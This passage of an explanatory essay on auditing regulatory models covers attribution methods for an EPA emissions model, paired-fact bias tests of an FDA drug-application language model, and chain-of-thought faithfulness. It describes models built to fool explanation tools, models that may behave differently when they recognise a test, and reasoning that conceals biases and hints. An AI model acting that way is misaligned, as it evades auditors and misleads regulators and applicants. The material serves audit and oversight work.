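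An auditor who can run the model can tell the versions apart by entering a turbine that breaks the pattern, such as a coastal one with cheap equipment. The cost model predicts 5 ppm for it and the region model predicts 9. An auditor who has only the predictions for existing turbines cannot run this test. Shuffling the correlated inputs as a group gives a stable result, as the last column of the table shows, but it doesn't show which of those inputs the model used.

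One proposed correction is to shuffle cost only among turbines in the same region. Fisher and colleagues call this conditional model reliance, and it measures the information that cost provides and region does not. It also avoids testing a model on combinations that could never occur. But in the invented data, all turbines in a region have the same cost, so shuffling within a region changes nothing, and the conditional reliance on cost is 1 even for the model that uses only cost. An auditor who relied on that number alone would wrongly conclude that this model does not use cost.

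Shapley values have a similar problem, because the software must substitute other costs to calculate what a model would predict without cost. If it draws them at random from the whole dataset, cost gets all the credit for the cost model's predictions. If it draws costs typical of the turbine's region, region gets half the credit, although the cost model never uses it. The first convention suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs enter the calculation. The second can help find proxies, because it credits inputs for information they share with others. Shapley values are hard to interpret if a report doesn't name the convention.

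### Model class reliance

Since equally accurate models can depend on different inputs, Fisher and colleagues propose measuring importance across all of the good ones. They start from a reference model and a tolerance, then consider every model of a chosen type whose expected error exceeds the reference model's by no more than that tolerance. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set:

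model class reliance = [lowest model reliance in the set, highest model reliance in the set]

If the top of the range is low, no good model of that type depends heavily on the variable, and if the bottom is high, every good model does. Among models that blend the cost and region rules above, the range for cost is 1 to 5, so the auditor can't determine from the data how important cost is.

This helps answer one defense an agency might raise. If EPA staff argued that the model needed location to be accurate, a range starting at 1 would count against them, since an equally good model without location exists. But in the example, the ranges for cost and region both start at 1, even though no equally good model drops both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) addresses this by recording each model's reliance on all variables together as one point. The three models in the table would appear as (5,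 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), so the reader could see that reducing reliance on one variable increases reliance on the other.

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect COMPAS itself, so they studied models that imitated its violent-recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They used 500 defendants to set up the models and the remaining 2,873 to measure reliance. They counted a model as good if its error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

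Shuffling race and sex together multiplied a good model's error by between 1.00 and 1.56. Allowing for sampling error raised the upper limit to 1.73. For age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex played at most a modest role in the scores, and a smaller one than the other three factors.

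An auditor without access to a vendor's model could try the same analysis with its published outputs. The conclusion depends on at least one of the good imitations relying on race, sex and their unmeasured proxies as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check from outside. The division of the variables is also debatable. Prior convictions may be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between racial groups. Any influence of race through prior convictions would then count toward the acceptable factors.

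In simulations, Fisher and colleagues fitted straight-line models to data from an increasingly curved relationship. Under moderate curvature, the intervals from model class reliance remained reliable while those from a standard method had begun to fail, but they were typically two to four times as wide as the standard method's. Under stronger curvature, both methods missed the true value too often, and larger samples generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. For complex models such as neural networks, calculating the range was still an unsolved problem when they wrote.

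Later researchers have worked on these weaknesses. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing measures of importance across good models were unstable, and estimates a distribution of importance so that the result is less sensitive to small changes in the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) deals with unobserved confounding, where something missing from the data affects both an input and the outcome. In the turbine case, that might be the quality of a plant's maintenance crew.

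Some of this work also indicates how misleading it can be to rely on a single model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best decision tree with rankings from at least 10,000 good ones. On a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order, the agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a banking dataset. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best, agreement on the banking data rose to 0.64. An auditor who cannot enumerate every good model may therefore still learn a lot from the best 100.

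None of these methods replaces a test of the model the agency used. Model class reliance describes models that EPA staff could have built, but a company that objects to its emissions limit has to address the model used to set it.

### How far to trust an attribution

A vendor could also design a model to hide its use of a forbidden variable. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this against two common explanation tools. Both tools explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of a case, and many of the copies combine values that no real case has. A vendor can build a model that detects these copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while using the forbidden variable on real cases. The variable then doesn't appear in the explanation. Researchers have since looked for defenses, including *SHLIME* (2025). For the gas-turbine model,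 the simplest precaution is to build the test cases from real turbines and change one fact at a time within realistic limits. The auditor should also confirm that the model reproduces the estimates in the EPA's files, in case the vendor has removed the forbidden variable from the version supplied for the audit.

Honest error is probably a bigger worry for an agency than deliberate deception. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), SHAP scores can credit an irrelevant input, give no credit to a relevant one, or rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose, for example, that hot weather adds 4 ppm to the predicted emissions of large turbines and nothing to those of small ones, and that half of all turbines are large and half of all days are hot. For a small turbine on a hot day, the Shapley share for temperature is +0.5 ppm, even though no change in temperature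 would alter that turbine's estimate. The method credits temperature because it averages over cases in which the turbine's size is still unknown, and some of those turbines are large.

SHAP is designed to divide credit fairly among a model's inputs, measured from an average starting point, so its defenders can reasonably say that it is a mistake to read the result as a prediction of what would happen if the temperature changed. People who read audit reports will often make this mistake, so the auditor should rerun the model with the input changed before publishing any claim about that input.

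Correlation sets a harder limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking for a single model can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every input. For the cost and region models, a faithful ranking puts cost first in one and region first in the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that suits both has to declare a tie, so it is not complete. The top-ranked input was unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets examined. The paper's partial solution is to average attributions over many models, which gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. But the EPA may have used only one of those models, and the average does not show which input drove that model, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

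Several attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP and two other methods on the internal features of a language model. The methods correlated with one another (0.42 to 0.80 in one part of the model) but corresponded poorly with the effects of intervening on the features directly. Those figures don't carry over to a turbine formula, which is much simpler, but the methods share assumptions and so can still share errors. Auditors can check the attributions by intervening directly on the numerical model, which takes little compute.

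### Using a readable model from the start

An agency could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a readable model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that agencies, courts and hospitals should do this whenever the stakes are high. In her view, attempts to explain opaque models tend to perpetuate bad practice and could seriously harm society. A readable model needs no separate explanation because people can follow its calculation directly, while an explanation of an opaque model is a simplification that will sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

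*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. One of its cautionary examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the EPA's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, whose calculations the public could not check.

There are good replies to this argument. For text and images, readable models perform much worse than the best opaque ones, and no short formula could replace the model that reads drug applications. Where an opaque model is more accurate, insisting on a simpler one may lead to a worse limit and more pollution. A readable model may also still have a hidden variable. Anyone can understand "9 ppm on the coast, 5 inland," but they can't tell from the rule that one company owns most of the coastal plants.

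Rudin's argument is stronger for the gas-turbine model, which has only a handful of measured inputs. In that setting, a simple formula often does nearly as well as a complicated one. The Rashomon effect gives some further reason for optimism, since a large collection of good models may include a simple one. EPA staff could fit a readable model first and use an opaque one only if it reduced the error enough to matter for the emissions limit. They should then publish both results so that commenters can judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of clarity.

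### The EPA's simulation models

Many of the numerical models behind EPA rules use equations written by people rather than machine learning. MOVES estimates pollution from vehicles by combining how much people drive with emission rates for each type of vehicle, fuel and driving condition. The EPA has used OMEGA to estimate which technologies carmakers would add to meet a greenhouse-gas standard, and at what cost. The Integrated Planning Model, from the consulting firm ICF, calculates the cheapest way for power companies to meet electricity demand within given pollution limits. The EPA can document the equations in all three models.

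The hidden variables in such models are more likely to be assumptions and input data. A power-sector model needs a future gas price, a rate of growth in demand, and a cost for each type of control equipment. Someone chooses these values, and the EPA may not mention the choice in its reasons for the final rule. A value may be in one cell of one of the hundreds of spreadsheets the EPA published, so it is technically disclosed but few commenters will notice it.

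Models that search for the cheapest option can also react abruptly. In an invented example, a coal plant can meet a new limit by installing equipment, at $40 per megawatt-hour, or shut down and be replaced by a gas plant, at $42, so the model selects the equipment. If cheaper gas lowers the gas plant's cost by $1, the result stays the same, and an analyst who tested only that change would report that the gas price doesn't matter. If the cost falls by $3, the model closes the coal plant and every other plant with the same costs. An auditor should therefore look for the values at which the model's result changes, and should vary related assumptions together, since growing demand for electricity can push up the price of gas.

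The EPA training module *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses* (2015) builds on the agency's March 2009 guidance on developing, evaluating and applying environmental models. That guidance recommends peer review, checking data quality, comparing the model with observations, and analyzing sensitivity and uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis measures how the output responds to a change in an input. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much doubt about the inputs carries over to the output. The most important assumptions to audit are those that have a strong effect on the output and are also highly uncertain, unlike a well-measured physical constant, which can have a strong effect but little uncertainty.

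Evaluation has often started too late to catch the most important choices. The National Academies found that evaluation at the EPA and elsewhere traditionally began only when staff built or applied a model, partly because people underestimated the effect of earlier errors. Early decisions include what problem the model should solve and what to leave out. A model can also stay in use after the people who made those decisions have left. MOBILE, the predecessor of MOVES, went through several versions and major scientific changes over more than two decades.

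The formal explanation of a rule may not fill this gap. The Knight Institute essay notes that when the EPA justifies an emission limit, it describes the technical studies and how they support the number, but rarely how it framed the analysis or whom it consulted at each step. The essay recommends a provenance statement that records who developed a model and how, what review it had at each stage, and which participants had conflicts of interest.

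For the gas-turbine model, such a statement would record who supplied the measurements and who decided which turbines to exclude. The auditor could then rerun the model, leaving out each company's data in turn. If leaving out one company's measurements moved the estimated limit from 5 ppm to 8 ppm (both figures are invented), the source of the data would be a hidden variable. Every attribution method would give it a score of zero because the company's name is not an input.

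## Testing a language model by changing one fact at a time

The gas-turbine model has only a handful of inputs, so an auditor can divide its output among them. A drug application has no such short list of inputs. Software can score every word as a separate input, but the scores aren't very informative for a long dossier. The sponsor's name may appear on hundreds of pages, so deleting one mention barely changes the output, and each mention scores close to zero even if the name matters a great deal. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. In "no sign of liver injury", the word "no" reverses the finding, and a score for "liver" doesn't show whether the model interpreted the phrase as reporting injury or ruling it out. Deleting words one by one also leaves broken sentences that would never appear in a real file.

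Auditors can avoid these problems by changing facts instead of words. A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one case that differ in a single fact, and the auditor gives both to the same model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the factor, and decide in advance which output will count, such as whether the model reports a major deficiency.
2. Write two versions of each file that differ only in that fact, everywhere the fact appears.
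3. Have someone else check that nothing else changed.
4. Run each version several times, in a fresh session each time, with the agency's own prompt and settings.
5. Compare the decisions within each pair.

Many tests fail at step 3. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to test whether AI models prefer job applicants from prestigious universities, but the software that wrote the resumes gave one version a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree from a community college, so any preference could have been for the higher degree. An attempt to vary resume length failed because the shorter versions also left out real accomplishments. Changing a loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 12.4% to 39.6% worked well because the edit changed only one number.

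### The sponsor's name in 400 pairs

Suppose an auditor tests the drug-application reader on 400 applications, each prepared in two versions, one from a well-known company and one from an unknown company. (All the results in this example are invented.) In most pairs, the model gives both versions the same answer. In 31 pairs it reports a major deficiency only for the unknown company, and in 13 pairs only for the well-known one. The model therefore reports a major deficiency in 18 more of the 400 applications when they come from the unknown company, a difference of 4.5 percentage points.

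McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 44 pairs in which the answers differ. If the name had no effect, chance should push roughly as many pairs one way as the other. The test statistic is:

(31 − 13)² ÷ (31 + 13) = 324 ÷ 44 = 7.36

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 7 times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.007). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.3 to 7.7 points, so the effect could be minor or fairly serious.

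This is good evidence if the sponsor's name was the only factor the auditor tested. But if the auditor tested 40 factors and none had any effect, about two would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, which the sponsor result doesn't meet. The auditor should then test the sponsor's name alone on a fresh sample of applications, where the 0.05 threshold applies again.

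If the true difference is 4.5 points and reversals are equally common, about 430 new pairs would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true difference is 3 points, the auditor would need about 960. Planning for 960 is safer, because a result that stands out among 40 is often partly due to chance. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance from the smallest difference that would matter. It also warns that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

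A third version with no company name would show whether the model marks down unknown companies or is lenient toward famous ones. Howell and colleagues included such a blind condition in their study of AI peer review. In drug review, leniency could let a real safety problem through, while excessive strictness would delay a good drug.

Changing one fact can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its yes-or-no answer or rating. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers consistently favored authors from highly ranked institutions, and that some of the models' biases were more pronounced in the probabilities behind their ratings than in the ratings themselves. For example, a model might rate both versions of a paper 6 but give 7 a higher probability for one of them. Auditors with access to these probabilities should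 record them.

### Separating the effect from run-to-run variation

Because the model's answers vary between runs, some of the 44 reversals would have happened without a change of name. McNemar's test accounts for this, since random reversals should fall about equally in both directions. The auditor can also measure the background variation by giving the model two identical copies of each file. Suppose the answers to identical copies differ in 30 of 400 pairs, 16 one way and 14 the other. Most of the 44 reversals are then probably noise, and a company could not use any one of them to prove that it lost an approval because of its name. The evidence for a sponsor effect is the imbalance between the two directions, which is 18 pairs when the name changes and 2 when the files are identical.

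Repeated runs make the estimate more precise. If the model reports a major deficiency in 8 of 10 runs for the unknown company and 6 of 10 for the well-known one, the difference for that application is 20 percentage points. The auditor calculates this difference for each application and averages the results.

Ten runs on each of 400 applications count as 400 cases, not 4,000, because all the runs on one file share whatever is peculiar to that file. Kraishan (2026) followed this rule in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a study of how irrelevant features of a prompt affect seven models. He ran every condition ten times but based his statistical tests on the number of scenarios. The rule can make it hard to reach statistical significance when there are few scenarios. One change to the prompt reduced a bias in all five scenarios that tested for it, but the result fell just short of significance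 (p = 0.057). An auditor with a limited budget will usually learn more from additional applications than from additional runs.

### An automated search for unlisted factors

An auditor who works from the statutes will test price and company size, but would probably not think of testing a formal writing style. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for unverbalized factors, which change a language model's decision although the model doesn't cite them as reasons. It works as follows:

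1. Software sorts the files into ten groups of similar content and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files and proposes factors that might sway a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
2. Another language model writes the paired versions for each factor. A third rates a sample of the pairs, and the search drops the factor unless at least 75% of them isolate it well.
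3. The tested model decides a sample of the original files. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that factor, because it isn't hidden.
4. The tested model decides the pairs, starting with about 200 and doubling the number at each stage. Where the two decisions differ, a language model checks whether either explanation cites the factor, and the 30% limit applies again.
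5. McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction determines which factors remain. Testing ends early for a factor with very strong evidence, or with less than a 1% chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the cost.

The researchers applied the search to seven models from 2025, using 1,336 resumes, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 hidden effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. Some overlap, because the search often tested one factor in several ways. All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favored minorities. Safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite biases, though the researchers had no direct evidence of this.

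One of the two largest effects was in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model flagged this income as implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American. When changing the ethnicity changed the decision, the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its responses.

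The search also found factors few people would have listed. The open-weight model QwQ-32B was more likely to choose job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. To learn why, the researchers tested four languages on four other models. In the first 200 pairs, Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German mostly had little effect, so the models may have been responding to ethnicity rather than language skills. This explanation is tentative because the differences were not statistically significant after the full correction. An auditor who found a sponsor effect could run similar follow-up tests, such as testing whether a small company with a familiar name did better than a large one with an unfamiliar name.

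For drug applications, the search might propose factors such as the country where the trials took place, the contractor that ran them or the number of appendices. FDA reviewers could add their own, since the software also accepts suggestions from people.

Unlike the search, an audit of a government tool should test every forbidden factor, whether or not the model cites it. The search excluded proficiency in English because the model cited it in 79% of its responses, even though it shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than any hidden factor. If the drug-application reader wrote that it had marked down an application because of the drug's price, price would not be hidden, but it would still be a forbidden reason.

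The method also needs many files. With 400 pairs, of which 20% reverse, Arcuschin and colleagues calculate an 80% chance of detecting a 6.3-point effect at the 0.05 threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, the effect would have to be 9.2 points. Both are larger than any hidden effect they found, so an agency with only 400 suitable applications would probably miss most effects of the size they report. Averaging several runs per file would reduce the noise.

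### How reliable the search is

To test the search, the researchers planted biases in a model, Gemma 3 27B. They told it to favor certain applicants and either conceal this or state it openly. The search found 34 of the 40 concealed biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks the explanations wrongly counted the planted factor as cited. On a separate set of 100 responses, that model's judgments matched human judges' 84% of the time, and it too often counted a factor as cited. The search is therefore more likely to miss a hidden factor than to report one falsely.

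Poor edits were a bigger problem. The quality check in step 2 removed 235 of the 556 proposed factors (42%), including 65% of those for resumes. The failure rate could well be higher for drug applications, which are much longer and more technical than resumes. A pharmacologist might also notice a confounding change that the AI rater missed.

Results varied somewhat between repeated searches. Five searches of the same model's loan decisions all found a gender effect, but only four found an effect of formal tone and only two found an ethnicity effect. No two searches found opposite effects. A single search that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

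The researchers report all 52 effects as significant, but a third of them have published 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This mismatch arises mostly because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two unrelated groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals wider than necessary. An agency that publishes results of this kind should use a paired interval.

### Tests for reviewing scientific evidence

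A drug reviewer compares and combines studies, so an auditor should also test whether the model does this sensibly. Some changes to a file should alter the recommendation and others should not:

| Change to the application | What a sound reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| Put the same studies in a different order | Reach the same conclusion |
| Replace one strong trial with several weak ones | Have less confidence in the drug |
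| Split one trial's results across several reports | Reach the same conclusion |
| Remove the main trial | Have much less confidence, or ask for the data |
| Ask whether to refuse the drug instead of whether to approve it | Reach the same conclusion |

Removing a document is the simplest way to find out whether the model used it. If the drug-application reader recommends approval just as often without the main trial, it must be relying on something else. That could be the sponsor's summary, so the auditor should remove the trial's results from there too. The auditor should also try removing an unimportant document of similar length, in case the model is reacting to the shorter file.

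### The order of the studies

Eight studies can appear in 40,320 different orders, too many to test in practice. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more practical design, which moves the one document that contains the answer through every position. For eight studies, that takes eight versions of the file.

The order in which a model sees two texts can strongly affect which one it prefers. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent answers in 908 cases. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose the first both times. DeepSeek V4 Flash was inconsistent in 142 cases and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

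The direction of the effect can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini usually favored the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) concludes that none of the corrections tested removed the bias completely, and that consistency depends on the prompt and the rest of the setup as well as the model. The FDA would therefore have to run the test with Elsa's own prompts and search software.

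The order of the options can also affect the choices of more capable models. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a machine-learning paper and a copy with a planted flaw. They often chose the sound paper in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, it identified the flaw in 92% of its explanations for the right choice. It could recognize the flaw in those cases, but it still chose the flawed paper when the two were swapped. In a drug review, a model with the same weakness could catch a badly designed trial only when that trial comes first.

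Dates may also affect a model's answer. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that when sources conflict, models follow the more recent one more consistently than they follow explicit information about reliability. An auditor could swap the dates of a large trial and a small one to see whether the model starts to favor the small one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One clinical trial often produces several papers, and a model that treats each as a separate trial will overestimate the evidence. This is a specific case of the FDA's concern about tools that count papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested for such double counting in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using real publications, including some on the migraine drug erenumab. GPT-5.5 first read a report of the STRIVE trial. When the researchers asked which of two further papers came from an independent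 trial, it answered correctly all ten times. But when they gave it the other paper, which also reported on STRIVE, and asked for an overall judgment of the evidence, it marked that paper as independent support all five times.

The result was the same for an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. The study is small because it covers only three cases, and repeating them doesn't add more. But it shows that an agency can't establish that a model handles duplicate evidence correctly just by asking it whether two papers come from the same trial. In two later cases, an instruction to group the papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none, without making the model ignore the independent trial. Other models gave mixed results.

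The way software divides a document can have a similar effect. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence either as one record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. In seven of eight comparisons, this increase was larger than the one from expanding a 40-word record to 160 words. An auditor of a system like HALO should therefore check whether the results change when the software cuts one trial report into more pieces than another.

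The next test replaces a strong trial with several weak ones, and it doesn't require any page of a real application to be false. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses a comparable design, in which a civil registry gives one birth date for a fictional person and social media accounts give another. Liu and colleagues report that, across 13 open-weight models, repeating a less credible source could reverse the preference for more credible ones. To test a model that reads drug applications, the auditor could replace a trial of 2,000 patients with five uncontrolled studies of 40 patients each, all reporting the same benefit. If the recommendation became more favorable, the model would be giving more weight to the number of studies than to their quality.

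### The wording of the question

A reviewer could give the model that reads drug applications the same file twice, asking once whether the drug is safe enough to approve and once whether it is too dangerous to approve. The model should reach the same conclusion both times. Psychologists call a change in conclusion caused by the wording of the question a framing effect.

Kraishan measured framing and five other biases in seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Changing the frame moved the models' answers by about a third of the answer scale on average, in the opposite direction from the usual human pattern. Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number in the prompt, moved their estimates toward that number by about 16% of the scale. An FDA prompt could cause anchoring by mentioning that a typical application has 12 deficiencies. Each figure comes from only five scenarios, but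 the direction was the same in all seven models. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, including framing and anchoring, and found that 17.8% to 57.3% of answers matched the human bias. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9% but worsened one by up to 8.8%. Counting only answers that match the human bias would miss what Kraishan found, because a model that shifts in the opposite direction from people appears to resist the bias. An auditor should therefore record shifts in either direction.

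### What paired tests can miss

An edit can create an implausible case. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' loan applications, the software gave a man named Miguel Garcia a Hindu religious affiliation, and a model might react to the unusual combination rather than to the religion. The same could happen if an auditor put an unknown company's name on an application that refers to the sponsor's dozens of earlier products. Removing those references from both versions avoids the contradiction, but then the test covers only the name, not other signs of a large company. The auditor can also use several names of each type so the result doesn't depend on one odd name.

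Some factors matter only in combination. In one check in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), AI judges always declared a tie between two identical plain answers, whichever came first. Order affected their verdicts only when one answer displayed citations and the other did not. An auditor who tested order only on plain answers would have missed this effect. Since nobody can test every combination, the auditor should ask reviewers which ones are plausible, such as an unknown sponsor and a foreign trial site.

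The choice of test files also limits the conclusions. If all 400 applications are for heart drugs, the test can't detect a factor that matters only for gene therapies. Applications with obvious faults will get the same answer whatever the sponsor's name, so a sample needs borderline cases to reveal a small bias. But a sample of only borderline cases will exaggerate how often the name matters in ordinary work. Results for one task may not apply to another. For instance, the preference for formal writing in loan decisions was not significant when Arcuschin and colleagues tested for it in hiring.

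A more basic problem is that the model could recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Hundreds of nearly identical applications, made-up company names or an instruction to be fair could all reveal the test. In the planted-bias experiment, the researchers warned the model that a detection system would analyze its answers. The model hid many of the planted biases when explaining its decisions, but the decisions still showed them. If a model also changed its decisions when it recognized a test, it could treat the two versions of an application equally in the audit and unequally in daily use.

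The auditor can reduce this risk by using real applications, keeping the agency's usual prompt and mixing the test files with ordinary work. Running each version of a file in a fresh session also helps, because the model never sees the two together. The auditor should also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test, though finding none proves little.

The auditor can also use the agency's logs to check whether the model behaves differently when it is tested. In an invented example, the drug-application reader reported a major deficiency in 30% of applications during normal use. The auditor runs the same applications again, unedited, on the same version of the model but under test conditions. If the rate falls to 20%, something about the test has changed the model's behavior, and the auditor should find out what before trusting a finding of no sponsor effect. If the rate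 stays at 30%, there is less reason to worry that the model recognized the test, but it could still be treating companies more equally during the test without changing the overall rate.

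## Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The drug-application reader gives a written reason for each deficiency it lists. Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A model writes one piece of text at a time, calculating each piece from the original documents and what it has written so far, so the written steps can contribute to the answer. But because the model still uses the documents at every step, a sponsor's name on the first page can affect the recommendation without ever appearing in the reasoning.

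A regulator could easily file a model's chain of thought as the explanation for a decision. It is readable, takes little extra work to produce and resembles the account the law requires of how an agency got from the facts to its choice. Many researchers treat it in a similar way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of a sample of papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 16 of the 42 on medical AI, presented it as a way to interpret a model.

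The agency would also have to decide which text to file, because the reasoning before an answer can differ from the explanation in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases and only in the visible answer in 0.5%. An agency that saved only the answers would often discard the only mention of what had influenced them.

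### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what caused its answer. An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and correct if its facts and science are right. In the invented liver case, the explanation was plausible and its figures were accurate, but it was unfaithful because changing the sponsor's name reversed the recommendation. An explanation can also be faithful and wrong. For example, a model might misread a file, recommend refusal because it thinks the main trial had no control group, and give that as its reason.

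Drug reviewers can judge from the file whether an explanation is plausible and correct, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the model's output. To check that, someone has to change something and run the model again.

### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

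disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

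Anthropic researchers applied the test to newer models in their 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, some on graduate-level science. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the answers it had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so an agency should not take length as a sign of completeness.

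Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size.

These figures do not prove that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

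Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. The models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the opinion of a Stanford professor only 53.9% of the time. A sponsor's reputation seems closer to the professor's opinion, since both encourage deference without suggesting that anyone broke a rule.

Even the 53.9% depends on the method used to judge the explanations. It comes from an AI judge that looked for signs that the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes," put the rate at 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and still present the conclusion as its own work. The AI judge's stricter standard is more useful for an audit, because a report can name the sponsor in its first line without disclosing that the name affected the recommendation.

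Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning in a fairly low percentage of responses to ordinary prompts. Newer models may be harder to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

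### Cues in retrieved documents

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, whereas a tool like Elsa also finds material by searching files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested topics, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with text that revealed the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a software tool's search. The researchers then measured how often an answer followed the user's preference without any sign in the reasoning that the model had decided to do so:

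hidden adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

In an invented example where half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, hidden adoption is 20% of all answers. In all 15 models, hidden adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the text came from the tool. It was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

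An agency probably can't rely on an instruction to solve this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how it had shaped the answer. The gap between the two routes narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came mainly from a rise in hidden adoption of text in the user's message.

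The study concerned a user's politics rather than a sponsor's name, and it did not include the commercial models that agencies usually buy. But the model reading drug applications would face similar conditions, because a search tool would supply raw documents from which it could infer the sponsor's identity.

### Altering the reasoning

A hint test treats every omission of the hint as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, since no short text can describe everything a model calculates. They took answers from three small models that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it despite omitting the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40%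 of cases for one model, and mostly in less than 20% for the other two.

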